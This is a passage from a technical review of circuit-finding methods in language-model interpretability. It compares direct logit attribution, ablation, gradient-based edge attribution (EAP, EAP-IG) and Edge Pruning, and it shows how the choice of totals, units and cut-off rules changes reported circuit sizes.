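| Phi, layer 36 head 33, determinants | +2.89 | −0.46 | +0.01 |
| Phi, layer 36 head 33, calculus | +3.99 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma, layer 60 head 5, calculus | About 0 | −1.01 | −0.45 |
| Gemma, layer 60 head 4, calculus | About 0 | +1.36 | +0.51 |

The Phi head had the highest DLA score of any head in the five models and outscored every MLP block in Phi, but ablating it did almost nothing. The two Gemma heads had essentially no direct effect, yet ablating them clearly moved the lead. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the Gemma heads act through later MLP blocks. A circuit chosen by DLA would include the Phi head and leave out both Gemma heads.

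DLA correctly measured the Phi head's direct effect, which was 2.89 logits toward the chosen sign on determinants. But the direct effect poorly predicted what would happen without the head. If the lead hardly changes when the head's term is removed, the remaining terms must together have risen by nearly as much, whether through later components or through the normalisation.

Ablation isn't an infallible standard for judging DLA, either. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a naive implementation of single-head ablation with a corrected one on a copying task in GPT-2 small. The corrected version acts before the layer projects its heads' outputs into the residual stream. The correlation between the two versions' scores was 0.057, and their top five heads had none in common. The corrected version ranked heads very consistently across two sets of prompts,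 with a rank correlation of 0.974. So some published disagreements between DLA and ablation could be due to faulty ablation code.

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) instead compared heads with equally large contributions. Their models had to find a fact in a long text when the question might share no words with the fact. They projected each head's output onto the answer token, as in DLA, but split the contribution by where the head was reading. A head scored high if its contribution came from the relevant passage and low if it came from the rest of the text.

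In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to zero. Ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. The lowest-scoring heads pushed toward the answer about as strongly as the highest-scoring ones, but ablating them did no more harm than ablating random heads.

A plain ranking by direct logit attribution would have mixed these two groups. Part of the reason may be that Gema and colleagues projected onto the answer token alone, which also credits heads that raise the answer and its competitors equally. Scoring the logit difference would remove those heads, but it would not correct for erasure or self-repair.

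Gema and colleagues also compared their top ten heads with the top ten from single-component patching. Only two heads appeared on both lists in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. The projection picked out some heads in Gemma's first layer that patching did not. They couldn't tell whether later components cancel what these heads write or whether backups hide their importance from patching. They therefore claim that the heads on their list matter collectively, but not that each one matters individually.

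Researchers have a good defence for using DLA, because it is exact for direct effects and takes little compute. Gema and colleagues estimate that patching every head takes about 100 times as much. Many studies also use DLA only as a first screen. Lieberum and colleagues, for instance, presented their 45 components only as the final part of a circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by DLA and then ablates or patches the selected heads together. It explicitly avoids assuming that the scores add up to the true effect, and it does not treat successful patching as proof that the heads would be sufficient alone.

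When DLA is used to shortlist components, wrongly including one is easier to fix than leaving one out. A joint search can later discard a component whose output gets erased, but no later test of the shortlist will recover a component that was left out. Lieberum and colleagues dealt with this by working backwards from the final heads to find the components that feed them, which is how they worked out what the layer-24 head does. This can recover components that act through others, but it is much less likely to find backups, which contribute very little until something else fails.

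## How does the count change with signs, totals and the unit counted?

Many papers describe a circuit as the components that carry some share of a prediction, such as 90%. That share depends on the total it is measured against, and when some contributions are negative, there are at least three possible totals. In this section, direct logit attribution (DLA) means the projection, whose signed terms add up to the logit.

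Suppose ten components contribute 4.0, 2.5, −2.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, −0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the predicted token's logit. The net is 7.0, the positive contributions sum to 9.4, and the absolute values sum to 11.8. The two largest contributions sum to 6.5, which is more than 90% of the net. It takes five components to reach 90% of the positive total and six to reach 90% of the absolute total, and those six include the −2.0 component, which lowers the logit.

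| Total | Value | Components for 80% | Components for 90% | Components for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 7.0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Positive contributions only | 9.4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Absolute values | 11.8 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The positive contributions add up to 134% of the net, and the negative ones bring the sum back to 100%, so the percentages aren't shares of a whole. The top two components carry 93% of the prediction only if the other eight, which sum to 0.5, cancel one another. But the −2.0 contribution might instead be a response to the 2.5 contribution, like the erasing heads that Janiak and colleagues found, and then that pair would add only 0.5.

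More cancellation also makes a net-based circuit smaller. If the −2.0 were −6.0, the net would be 3.0, and the largest component alone would exceed 90% of it, even though the positive contributions were unchanged. If the net were zero or negative, the rule would not give a sensible result.

### Fifty-three components or 24,000

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much this choice matters in real models. The main test model has the architecture of GPT-2 small, but Oskin trained it from scratch. A component here is either one MLP neuron or one attention channel, which is one of the 64 coordinates of what a head collects from other positions. The model has 46,080 of them. Each component's output is a fixed vector multiplied by a single number, so DLA can score both kinds in the same way:

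$$d_j = \frac{(u_y - \bar{u}) \cdot c_j}{\rho}.$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the average unembedding row over the whole vocabulary, and the other symbols are those of the DLA formula. Write $d_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th largest score and $|d|_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th largest absolute score. The three counts are the smallest $n$ that satisfies each of these conditions:

$$\text{net:} \quad \sum_{i \le n} d_{(i)} \ge 0.9 \sum_j d_j$$

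$$\text{positive:} \quad \sum_{i \le n} d_{(i)} \ge 0.9 \sum_j \max(d_j, 0)$$

$$\text{absolute:} \quad \sum_{i \le n} |d|_{(i)} \ge 0.9 \sum_j |d_j|$$

Oskin compared the net, positive and absolute totals on 115 predictions, each of which was the model's top choice with a probability of at least 0.3. Using the same scores each time, the median count was 53 components (0.1% of the model's components) with the net total, 11,974 (26%) with the positive total and 23,971 (52%) with the absolute total. Oskin considers the larger counts wrong because they treat the opposing contributions as part of the answer. Published studies don't all use the same total. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, chose their 45 components in Chinchilla to cover 80% of the positive total, and the net total would probably have given them fewer.

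The exact percentage matters much less with the net total. Across five of Oskin's models, an 80% threshold gave 18 to 25% fewer components than a 90% threshold, and a 99% threshold gave 16 to 25% more. For the main model, that is roughly 40 to 66 components.

Oskin attributes the stable count to a long tail of contributions that nets to almost nothing, so that a higher cut-off would add few components, but the arithmetic suggests a different reason. In the main model, the opposing contributions were a median of 20 times the net, so the positive ones were about 21 times the net, and 90% of the net is only about 4% of the positive total. The rule therefore stops near the top of the list, while the running sum is still rising, and the 54th component is probably almost as large as the 53rd. The count is stable because 80% and 99% of the net are close together relative to the positive total, so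 its stability doesn't show that the list has a natural end there.

Other choices affect the count more. The model needs fewer components for predictions it makes with more confidence, so Oskin warns against comparing circuit sizes measured at different levels of confidence. The median count also ranged from 45 to 107 across copies of the main model that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data.

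### What happens when the components are removed or isolated

Oskin also zeroed components at the position of the prediction, in order of contribution, until the model's top token changed. This took a median of 13 components. Zeroing random components changed at most 5% of predictions.

That median covers only the 73% of predictions that changed. On the rest, the model gave the same answer even with every component on the list removed. In a separate sweep that counted every prediction, half had changed only after 32 components were removed. The order of removal is also a problem, because on 11% to 28% of predictions, depending on the model, removing more components restored an answer that removing fewer had changed.

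Zeroing the top 4, 16 or 64 components lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42%, 50% and 47% of their summed contributions, respectively. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, but some of it could come from the final normalisation. In the released GPT-2, Oskin compared the token's logit with its margin over its closest rival, because the margin is less sensitive to shifts that affect every logit. At a typical number of removals, the two measures gave different results 39% of the time on whether the removal had hurt the prediction.

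In another test, Oskin kept a small set of components, zeroed every other neuron and attention channel at that position, and checked whether the model still produced the same token. To build each set, a search started with the components whose removal had changed the answer, restored the components that supplied their input until the model produced the right token again, and then removed every component that wasn't needed to produce it.

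Oskin tried this on 150 predictions and excluded the 12% that the model got right from the token embedding alone. The search succeeded on 115 of the remaining 132 or so, with a median of eight components. The eight components with the highest DLA scores were enough on only 7% of these predictions, and eight random ones were never enough. High-scoring components often depend on lower-scoring ones for their input, as the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads.

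### What the eight components leave out

Oskin's eight components perform less of the computation than a circuit in Wang and colleagues' sense. The ablation affected only one position and left all earlier positions intact. In the indirect-object task, the heads that detect the repeated name act earlier in the sentence, where the name recurs. Oskin's test would use their output without counting them. The count also excludes the rest of a kept attention channel's head, which determines where the channel attends.

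Each sufficient set also accounts for only one prediction. In the models where Oskin ran the search, 79% to 100% of the distinct components in these sets appeared in only one set. A circuit for a whole behaviour would be larger because it has to work on many prompts, although prompts from one task would probably share more components than passages of arbitrary text do.

Zeroing makes the test easier because it also deletes the contributions that favour other tokens. Oskin kept only the components selected with the net total. The predicted token stayed the same in 33% of cases when zeros replaced everything else, but in only 5% with average outputs and 3% with outputs from another input. When Oskin removed the selected components, the choice of replacement made little difference, and 74% to 81% of predictions changed.

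To check the small sets, Oskin replaced the missing components with a linear map that predicts each layer's usual update. A simpler search then found sufficient sets with a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when it replaced the missing components with zeros. This suggests that small sufficient sets don't depend on setting the other components to zero. But the map isn't a neutral replacement, because it produced the right token by itself on a quarter of predictions. Oskin excluded those predictions.

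Every step of the search also uses the known answer, by checking whether the right token has come back. The search can show that a small sufficient set exists, but it can't identify one in advance, and the set it finds is not the only one. There are about 5 × 10³² possible sets of eight components, so a search could succeed where random draws always fail, yet find sets that have little to do with how the model normally works. A stricter control would run the same search for a token the model did not choose.

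Two of Oskin's results do provide evidence against luck as the explanation. When Oskin moved the sets to a context with a different answer, they produced the original token only 7% of the time. When the search failed on a prediction, it had restored an average of 489 components, so restoring more components is not enough by itself.

### Twelve models from other developers

Oskin repeated the measurements on twelve published models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The net count ranged from 31 to 330, and the absolute count was 106 to 1,102 times as large. The table gives medians for six of the models.

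| Model | Net count | Absolute count | Removal changes the answer | Sufficient set | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 | 131 of 150 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 | 141 of 150 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 22 | 2 | 134 of 150 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 14 | 4 | 102 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 | 32 of 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 | 47 of 60 |

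The gap between net and absolute counts is clearly not limited to one model, but the models rank differently by circuit size depending on the measure. OPT has the smallest net count of the twelve models and the largest sufficient set, while Mistral has the largest net count and one of the smallest sufficient sets. A claim that one model has more compact circuits than another could therefore be reversed by using a different definition of circuit size.

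The sufficient sets of two components may be so small partly because the predictions were easy. For Qwen2.5 7B, the search failed on nearly half of the predictions, so the median describes only the others, which may be easier. In Gemma-3 1B, a single component was enough for 49 of 134 predictions, and a related sample of such cases consisted mostly of punctuation and function words.

### Can opposing contributions be netted away?

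Oskin favours the net total, arguing that the opposing contributions come from moving information between layers and keeping it organised, and have little to do with the choice of token. To test this, Oskin took pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but at which the model confidently predicts different next tokens. If some components specialised in suppressing the losing token, that token should receive unusually strong negative contributions.

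In all six models tested, the ratio of negative to positive contributions was within 0.02 of the ratio for another plausible token. In the main model, removing the eight most negative components raised the losing token's logit by 0.3, compared with 0.0 for the other token.

This is good evidence that most of the negative total isn't specific to any particular token. But the comparison uses medians over ordinary text, which could hide suppression that matters only in certain tasks. Oskin also describes the negative side as a mirror of the positive side. If both are mostly background, that is a reason to exclude both. Using the net total instead subtracts one from the other and attributes the difference to the largest positive components.

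For some behaviours, researchers want to explain the negative contributions, such as those of the indirect-object heads that push against the right name. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies DLA to a model told not to use a particular word. Attention contributions to that word turned negative in the last layers, while the MLP blocks kept pushing toward it. Both kinds of block contributed to the difference in suppression between successes and failures, but the MLP blocks contributed more. A list of the largest positive contributors would leave out the attention blocks that help the model comply.

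Averaging can hide a component in a similar way. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports an attention block in Qwen2.5 whose early and late effects are substantial but opposite in sign, so they nearly cancel in the overall average.

Researchers can remove part of the background more directly by subtracting each component's average output, because many components write nearly the same vector at every position. These constant outputs make up about three quarters of the contributions on each side in Oskin's main model. In one retrained copy, four attention channels wrote such large constants that using the net total gave circuits of one or two components, and that total was negative on 39% of the pairs. Subtracting the averages brought the count back to 94 components.

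Another option is to compare prompts with and without the task. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, start from DLA scores and pass the credit backward to earlier components. In GPT-2 small, first-layer components received high credit on every prompt. When they switched to matched prompts without the indirect-object task, members of the known circuit in layers 2–6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while first-layer components barely changed. Their method repeatedly divides by signed sums, which can inflate the credit enormously when contributions nearly cancel. To limit this, they keep the denominator above a fixed fraction of the absolute total.

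*READ* measures cancellation by dividing the size of the signed sum by the sum of absolute values. This ratio is 1 when all contributions have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. It is 0.59 for the list of ten and about 0.02 for Oskin's main model. Reporting it with a net count would tell readers how much cancellation the count does not show.

### Heads, neurons and edges

Circuit size also depends on what counts as one component. When Oskin scored whole heads instead of their channels, the net count in the main model fell from 53 to 24, and attention's share of the list rose from 27% to 45%. The shorter list covers more of the model, because its roughly 11 heads contain about 700 channels.

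Grouping adds contributions together before ranking them, which can raise or lower the count. In the list of ten, merging the 4.0 and the 2.5 reduces the net count from two to one. Merging the 2.5 with the −0.4 instead raises it to three, because the merged 2.1 and the 4.0 add up to just under 90% of the net total.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues report several circuit sizes for the same task, subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model must prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They scored components with gradients instead of DLA, so their scores include indirect effects. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

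Those circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs. An MLP block computes its neurons' activations, multiplies each one by a vector and adds up the results to produce its output. A single neuron can therefore affect every output coordinate, and reproducing its effect may take many coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons are the more natural unit because the block's nonlinear step acts on each one separately.

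The figure of 200 excludes attention heads because the test ablated only MLP neurons. Every head kept working, including any that carry information from the subject to the verb. Wang and colleagues counted 26 heads and no MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, while Oskin looks at only one position. The sizes of a circuit of 200 neurons, one of 26 heads and one of eight neurons and channels can't be compared, even as percentages, because each percentage has a different denominator.

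Counting edges gives a much larger number for the same task. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, ranked the connections between them, and needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, although their figure of up to 500,000 candidates would make it 20%. Two hundred neurons can have at most 19,900 one-way connections, so the edge circuit must involve at least about 450 nodes. The edge count is higher both because edges are a smaller unit and because the circuit has more nodes.

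In another experiment, they traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the model's top five logits, which gave 257 neurons. Those scores must add up to at least 128% of that sum. The total can exceed 100% partly because an early neuron and a later one that it acts through can both receive credit for the same effect. They then picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. They chose the 23 by judging which neurons people could interpret, so that number doesn't measure how many the model needs.

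## Do gradient-based methods also keep more than they need?

Gradient-based methods keep unnecessary edges on some tasks, but in small models whose circuits are known, they more often leave out necessary ones. Most automated circuit finding now uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching each edge, all at once. These estimates resemble the one-at-a-time patching that van Breda and Acar call direct logit attribution, and have little in common with the projection usually given that name. Missing necessary edges and keeping unnecessary ones are connected errors, because an essential edge with a low score can make a faithful circuit much larger.

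### Testing one edge at a time

The gradient methods are shortcuts for a slower search called ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. ACDC uses pairs of prompts, one "clean" and one "corrupted", with different right answers. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, the search starts at the model's output and works backward. At each edge, it replaces the signal from the clean prompt with the signal from the corrupted one and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, the search removes the edge. Otherwise, it keeps the edge and moves on to the edges that feed into it.

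The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), ACDC tests each removal with all earlier removals still in place, and accepts it if the average divergence rises by less than the threshold. This limits the increase from each edge but not the sum of the increases, which is the finished circuit's divergence from the full model. With a threshold of 0.0001, 30,000 removals could add up to a divergence of 3.

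As in iterative patching, testing each edge in the partly pruned model lets the search keep one of two interchangeable edges instead of dropping both. But according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding circuits, this takes one forward pass for each candidate edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and CodeLlama-13B has about 3.9 million. *CircuitKIT* recommends a gradient method as its default.

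### Replacing patching with a gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate runs. Because a component's input is a sum, patching the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ changes $v$'s input by $z'_u - z_u$, where $z_u$ is $u$'s output on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted one. Let $L$ be a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed, and let $\nabla_v L(s)$ be the gradient of that loss with respect to $v$'s input on the clean prompt $s$. If the loss changed along a straight line, patching the edge would raise it by exactly

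$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s).$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge by multiplying the difference in activation between two prompts by a gradient. One run on each prompt gives all the differences, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The simplest way to get a circuit is to keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, but the result often includes components with no input or no route to the output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, instead built circuits backward from the logits, at each step adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit.

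The straight-line assumption can fail badly. Suppose an edge carries a single number $a$, which is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and adds $2 \times \min(a, 1)$ to the logit difference. Patching the edge lowers the logit difference by 2. But at $a = 3$ the contribution has levelled off, so the gradient is zero and the EAP score is $(0 - 3) \times 0 = 0$, which puts the edge at the bottom of the ranking.

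Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to deal with this. It averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right).$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the prompts' token embeddings, which can be mixed in any proportion. If $a$ changes linearly with the mixing proportion, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 over five steps. The gradient of the loss is −2 at the first value and 0 at the others, so the average is −0.4 and the score is $(0 - 3) \times (-0.4) = 1.2$. This is still below the true effect of 2, but it is no longer zero.

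Blending also lets us use KL divergence as the loss. EAP can't use it, because on the clean prompt the model's divergence from itself is zero, and so is the gradient. Hanna and colleagues used five steps and found that any number above two gave similar circuits.

For relevance patching, *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing a model's output backward through its layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the score as the same product of activation difference and gradient, except that the backward pass runs through a modified copy of the model whose forward pass is unchanged. The method is meant to match real patching more closely while using similar compute to EAP.

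### Edges that interact

A perfect estimate of each edge's own effect would still be incomplete. Suppose two edges lead into the same component, and patching them changes its input by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, prove that for small changes, the effect of patching both differs from the sum of the two separate effects by approximately

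$$\Delta_1^\top Q \, \Delta_2,$$

where $Q$ holds the second derivatives of the performance measure with respect to the component's input.

EAP ignores $Q$. Patching one edge at a time captures the curvature in that edge's own effect but misses the joint term. EAP-IG captures part of the joint term, because all the edges change together as the prompt changes. Suppose two edges carry values $a$ and $b$, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and together add $2 \times \min(a + b, 1)$ to the logit difference. Either edge alone adds the full 2, so patching one edge at a time and EAP both give each edge a score of zero. EAP-IG with five steps gives each a score of 0.8, so it would probably keep both edges, one more than a faithful circuit needs, but patching or EAP might drop both.

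Tan and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict which edges belong to a circuit. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen other edge. The network's median AUROC was 0.946 when it could use the relations between edges and 0.926 when it could not, so the relations seem to help slightly on these small models.

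### Compared with an optimised circuit

Judging whether a circuit is too large requires a baseline, such as the smallest equally faithful circuit that a direct search can find.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, developed such a search. Edge Pruning leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1. Component $i$ then reads

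$$\sum_j \left[ m_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - m_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right],$$

where $y_j$ is component $j$'s output in the current run and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A value of 1 keeps the edge, 0 patches it, and anything in between mixes the two signals. Gradient descent adjusts all the values together to reduce the KL divergence from the full model, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges toward a target that rises during training. A second set of masks can switch off everything a component sends out, without which the search had trouble reaching small circuits. At the end, values above a threshold such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

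Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on a version of the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates. Edge Pruning found a circuit with about 1.2% of GPT-2 small's edges that matched the faithfulness and task performance of an ACDC circuit with about 3.2%. They report this as 2.65 times fewer edges. This figure measures the excess in ACDC, which does not use gradients, though it is often quoted in discussions of attribution.

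For EAP, they compared circuits of equal size instead, with about 3.4% of the edges.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names gives a divergence of about 0.69, so EAP's circuit did much worse than chance. It would have needed many more edges to match Edge Pruning, although the table doesn't show how many. More examples did not help EAP, which suggests that the problem is the approximation and not sampling noise. Some of the gap may come from keeping the top-scoring edges without checking that they connect. On two simpler tasks, one with a single template and one that only required a choice of pronoun, all three methods did about equally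 well except in the smallest circuits.

The table also gives reason to doubt the 2.65 figure. The ACDC circuit in that comparison was almost the same size as the one in the table, which did worse than a coin flip. Both circuits in the comparison may therefore reproduce the model poorly, and a stricter standard could give a different ratio.

Newer results give less support to the idea that gradient-based circuits are larger than they need to be. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares EAP-IG alone with Edge Pruning that starts from EAP-IG scores. It covers the indirect-object task in two small models and a multiple-choice task in one of them, and averages over many circuit sizes. The average distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.04 with the extra pruning and 0.03 without it. The pruned circuits scored higher on task performance, at 1.75 against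 1.59, but a score above 1 means that a circuit outperforms the full model, probably because it leaves out edges that work against the right answer. On these tasks, there is no sign that EAP-IG needs more edges than Edge Pruning to imitate the model, although averaging over sizes could hide a gap among the smallest circuits.

Comparisons at equal faithfulness also depend on how faithfulness is measured. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method, using EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a fourth method that learns a mask. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the better KL divergence was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts. Some disagreement is expected, because KL divergence compares whole probability distributions while their behavioural test depends mostly on the chosen answer.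 A small difference in size at equal KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that the larger circuit keeps more than it needs.

### Compared with real patching

Hanna and colleagues made a more direct comparison for gradient methods. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, they built circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges, scoring the edges either with EAP, with EAP-IG or by actually patching each edge. They rescaled faithfulness so that 1 means the full model's performance and 0 means its performance on corrupted prompts.

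On the indirect-object task, circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6, so the gradient methods needed more edges for the same result. The problem disappeared when EAP-IG used KL divergence as its loss instead of the logit difference, so at least part of the excess came from the choice of loss.

Omitting an important edge can make a circuit larger, as happened with EAP on subject–verb agreement. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block too low, although the behaviour depends on it, and many of the heads it selected had no input. After Hanna and colleagues removed the disconnected parts, nothing was left of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges. EAP-IG and real patching both scored this edge highly and avoided the problem.

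A small, faithful circuit can lack important components too. On a task that asks for a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems"), EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness by 2,000 edges. EAP got only halfway, and neither circuit based on real patching did as well as EAP-IG. Hanna and colleagues were wary of this result because the circuit might lack important heads that push against the right answer. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this could happen because KL divergence does not distinguish between raising the right answer and lowering the wrong ones.

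### Compared with a known circuit

A circuit may be incorrect whether it was found by optimisation or by patching. Tan and colleagues note that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary trained transformer. Researchers therefore also test their methods on models built to contain a known circuit.

The Tracr compiler turns a short program into transformer weights, so the circuit is known from the program. Edge Pruning recovered both Tracr circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues tried, with no wrong edges. But compiled models are easy cases because most of their weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a trained network.

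In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic models to carry out the same kind of program. They assigned each step of the program to a component. During training, they replaced that component's output with its output on another input, made the matching replacement in the program, and penalised the model if the two results differed. They also replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the answer, which stops the model from relying on those components.

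On 16 of these models, ACDC and EAP-IG separated circuit edges from other edges about equally well, while EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training had continued until every replacement gave the right result. This is the false-zero problem from the worked example, and EAP-IG seems to have solved it here by averaging over blended prompts.

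AUROC covers the whole ranking, so it doesn't show how many mistakes a particular circuit contains. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted the mistakes on the same 16 models, whose true circuits have two to eight edges.

| Method | False positives per model | False negatives per model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
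| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 1.65 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

The true circuits average 3.3 edges, but EAP returned about 1.9 on average and EAP-IG about 2.2, so both methods kept too few edges. In all nine models with a two-edge circuit, EAP-IG found one edge, missed the other and included no wrong edges. Most of the edges it wrongly included came from two models. Yin and colleagues' own method, which fits a regression to the model's activations and uses no patching, also erred mainly by missing edges, which made up 81% of its mistakes.

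These counts are the clearest evidence of omissions, but a lower cut-off would have replaced some omissions with false positives. The benchmark also makes excess unlikely, because training removes any influence from components outside the circuit. The models should therefore have few backups and no long tail of small contributions, the two things that make circuits large in ordinary language models. Each model also runs just one small program. Gupta and colleagues see the benchmark as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that fails on it won't be faithful in a large model. Passing is much weaker evidence about how many unnecessary edges the method would keep in a large model.

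### Reliable at the top, unreliable in the tail

The size of a circuit also depends on how accurate the estimates are for lower-ranked components. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) checked this in Llama-3.1-70B. The model had to complete abstract patterns, such as continuing AAABAAA with B. They scored its 5,120 heads on the same prompts, both by attribution patching and by actually patching each head.

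The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.983, but their Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the heads, was 0.60. The top 20 heads overlapped by 95%, the top 50 by 90% and the top 150 by 91%.

These figures are compatible because a few heads have large effects and most have almost none. The large effects dominate the Pearson correlation, while the Spearman correlation counts every position in the ranking equally. If the estimates are off by 0.01, two heads with effects of 0.5 and 0.3 stay in the right order, but two with effects of 0.004 and 0.003 could swap places. Pinier and colleagues conclude that attribution patching is good enough to select the most important heads, but the complete rankings are not interchangeable.

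Edges may be harder to score than heads. When Syed and colleagues first tested EAP, its scores explained only 27% of the variation in real patching scores (a correlation of about 0.52) and overestimated effects by a factor of about two. For the edge with the most extreme score, they traced the overestimate to a curve that was steep at the clean prompt and flatter further along, the reverse of the false zero case. Hanna and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 for EAP-IG on all six of their tasks, and lower correlations for EAP.

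EAP-IG's circuits were usually more faithful than EAP's, even though its ranking of all the edges matched the patching ranking less well. It agreed with patching better than EAP did only within roughly the first 50 edges. Hanna and colleagues' explanation is that most edges are nearly irrelevant, so only the order at the top matters. EAP-IG's partial credit for interactions may also help, since it can make scores more useful for building a circuit even as they become less like single-edge patching results.

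Gradient estimates therefore work almost as well as patching when the cut-off is near the top of the list. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the top 125 heads in patching order reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing, and those heads fall within the range where the two methods agree on about nine heads in ten. But a circuit that has to work with everything else ablated may need a much longer list. If the cut-off falls at the 2,000th head, estimation error probably determines much of the selection below the first few hundred. A different sample of prompts could replace many of those heads, so a researcher can't treat their inclusion as a finding about the model.

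Keeping more edges is also a poor way to recover an essential edge with a falsely low score, because we can't tell in advance how far down the list it will be. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) warns that EAP can miss critical interactions. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest running a fast method like EAP before Edge Pruning. As with a shortlist chosen by projection, this two-stage approach helps with missed edges only if the second search can restore them. Mondorf and colleagues' version can in principle, because it uses the scores as starting values for the mask and deletes no edges beforehand.

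## What rules are used to set the cut-off, and how do they work?

Most studies use one of six rules: a fixed number of components, a minimum score, a share of the total influence, a faithfulness target, a point on the trade-off between size and error, or a penalty for each component. Each rule fixes one quantity, such as the circuit's size or its faithfulness, and lets the others vary. The rules work on any list of scores, whether they come from direct logit attribution in its usual sense (the projection), from patching or from gradients.

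A hypothetical example shows how much the cut-offs from different rules can differ. Suppose a researcher takes the ten components from the earlier comparison of totals and ranks them by absolute score. The researcher then builds a circuit from the top component, another from the top two, and so on, each time ablating everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness is 0 for the fully ablated model and 1 for the full model.

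| Components kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the last one added | 4.0 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Faithfulness | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Faithfulness falls twice, each time because a component with a negative score has joined the circuit.

### Cutting by size, score or share

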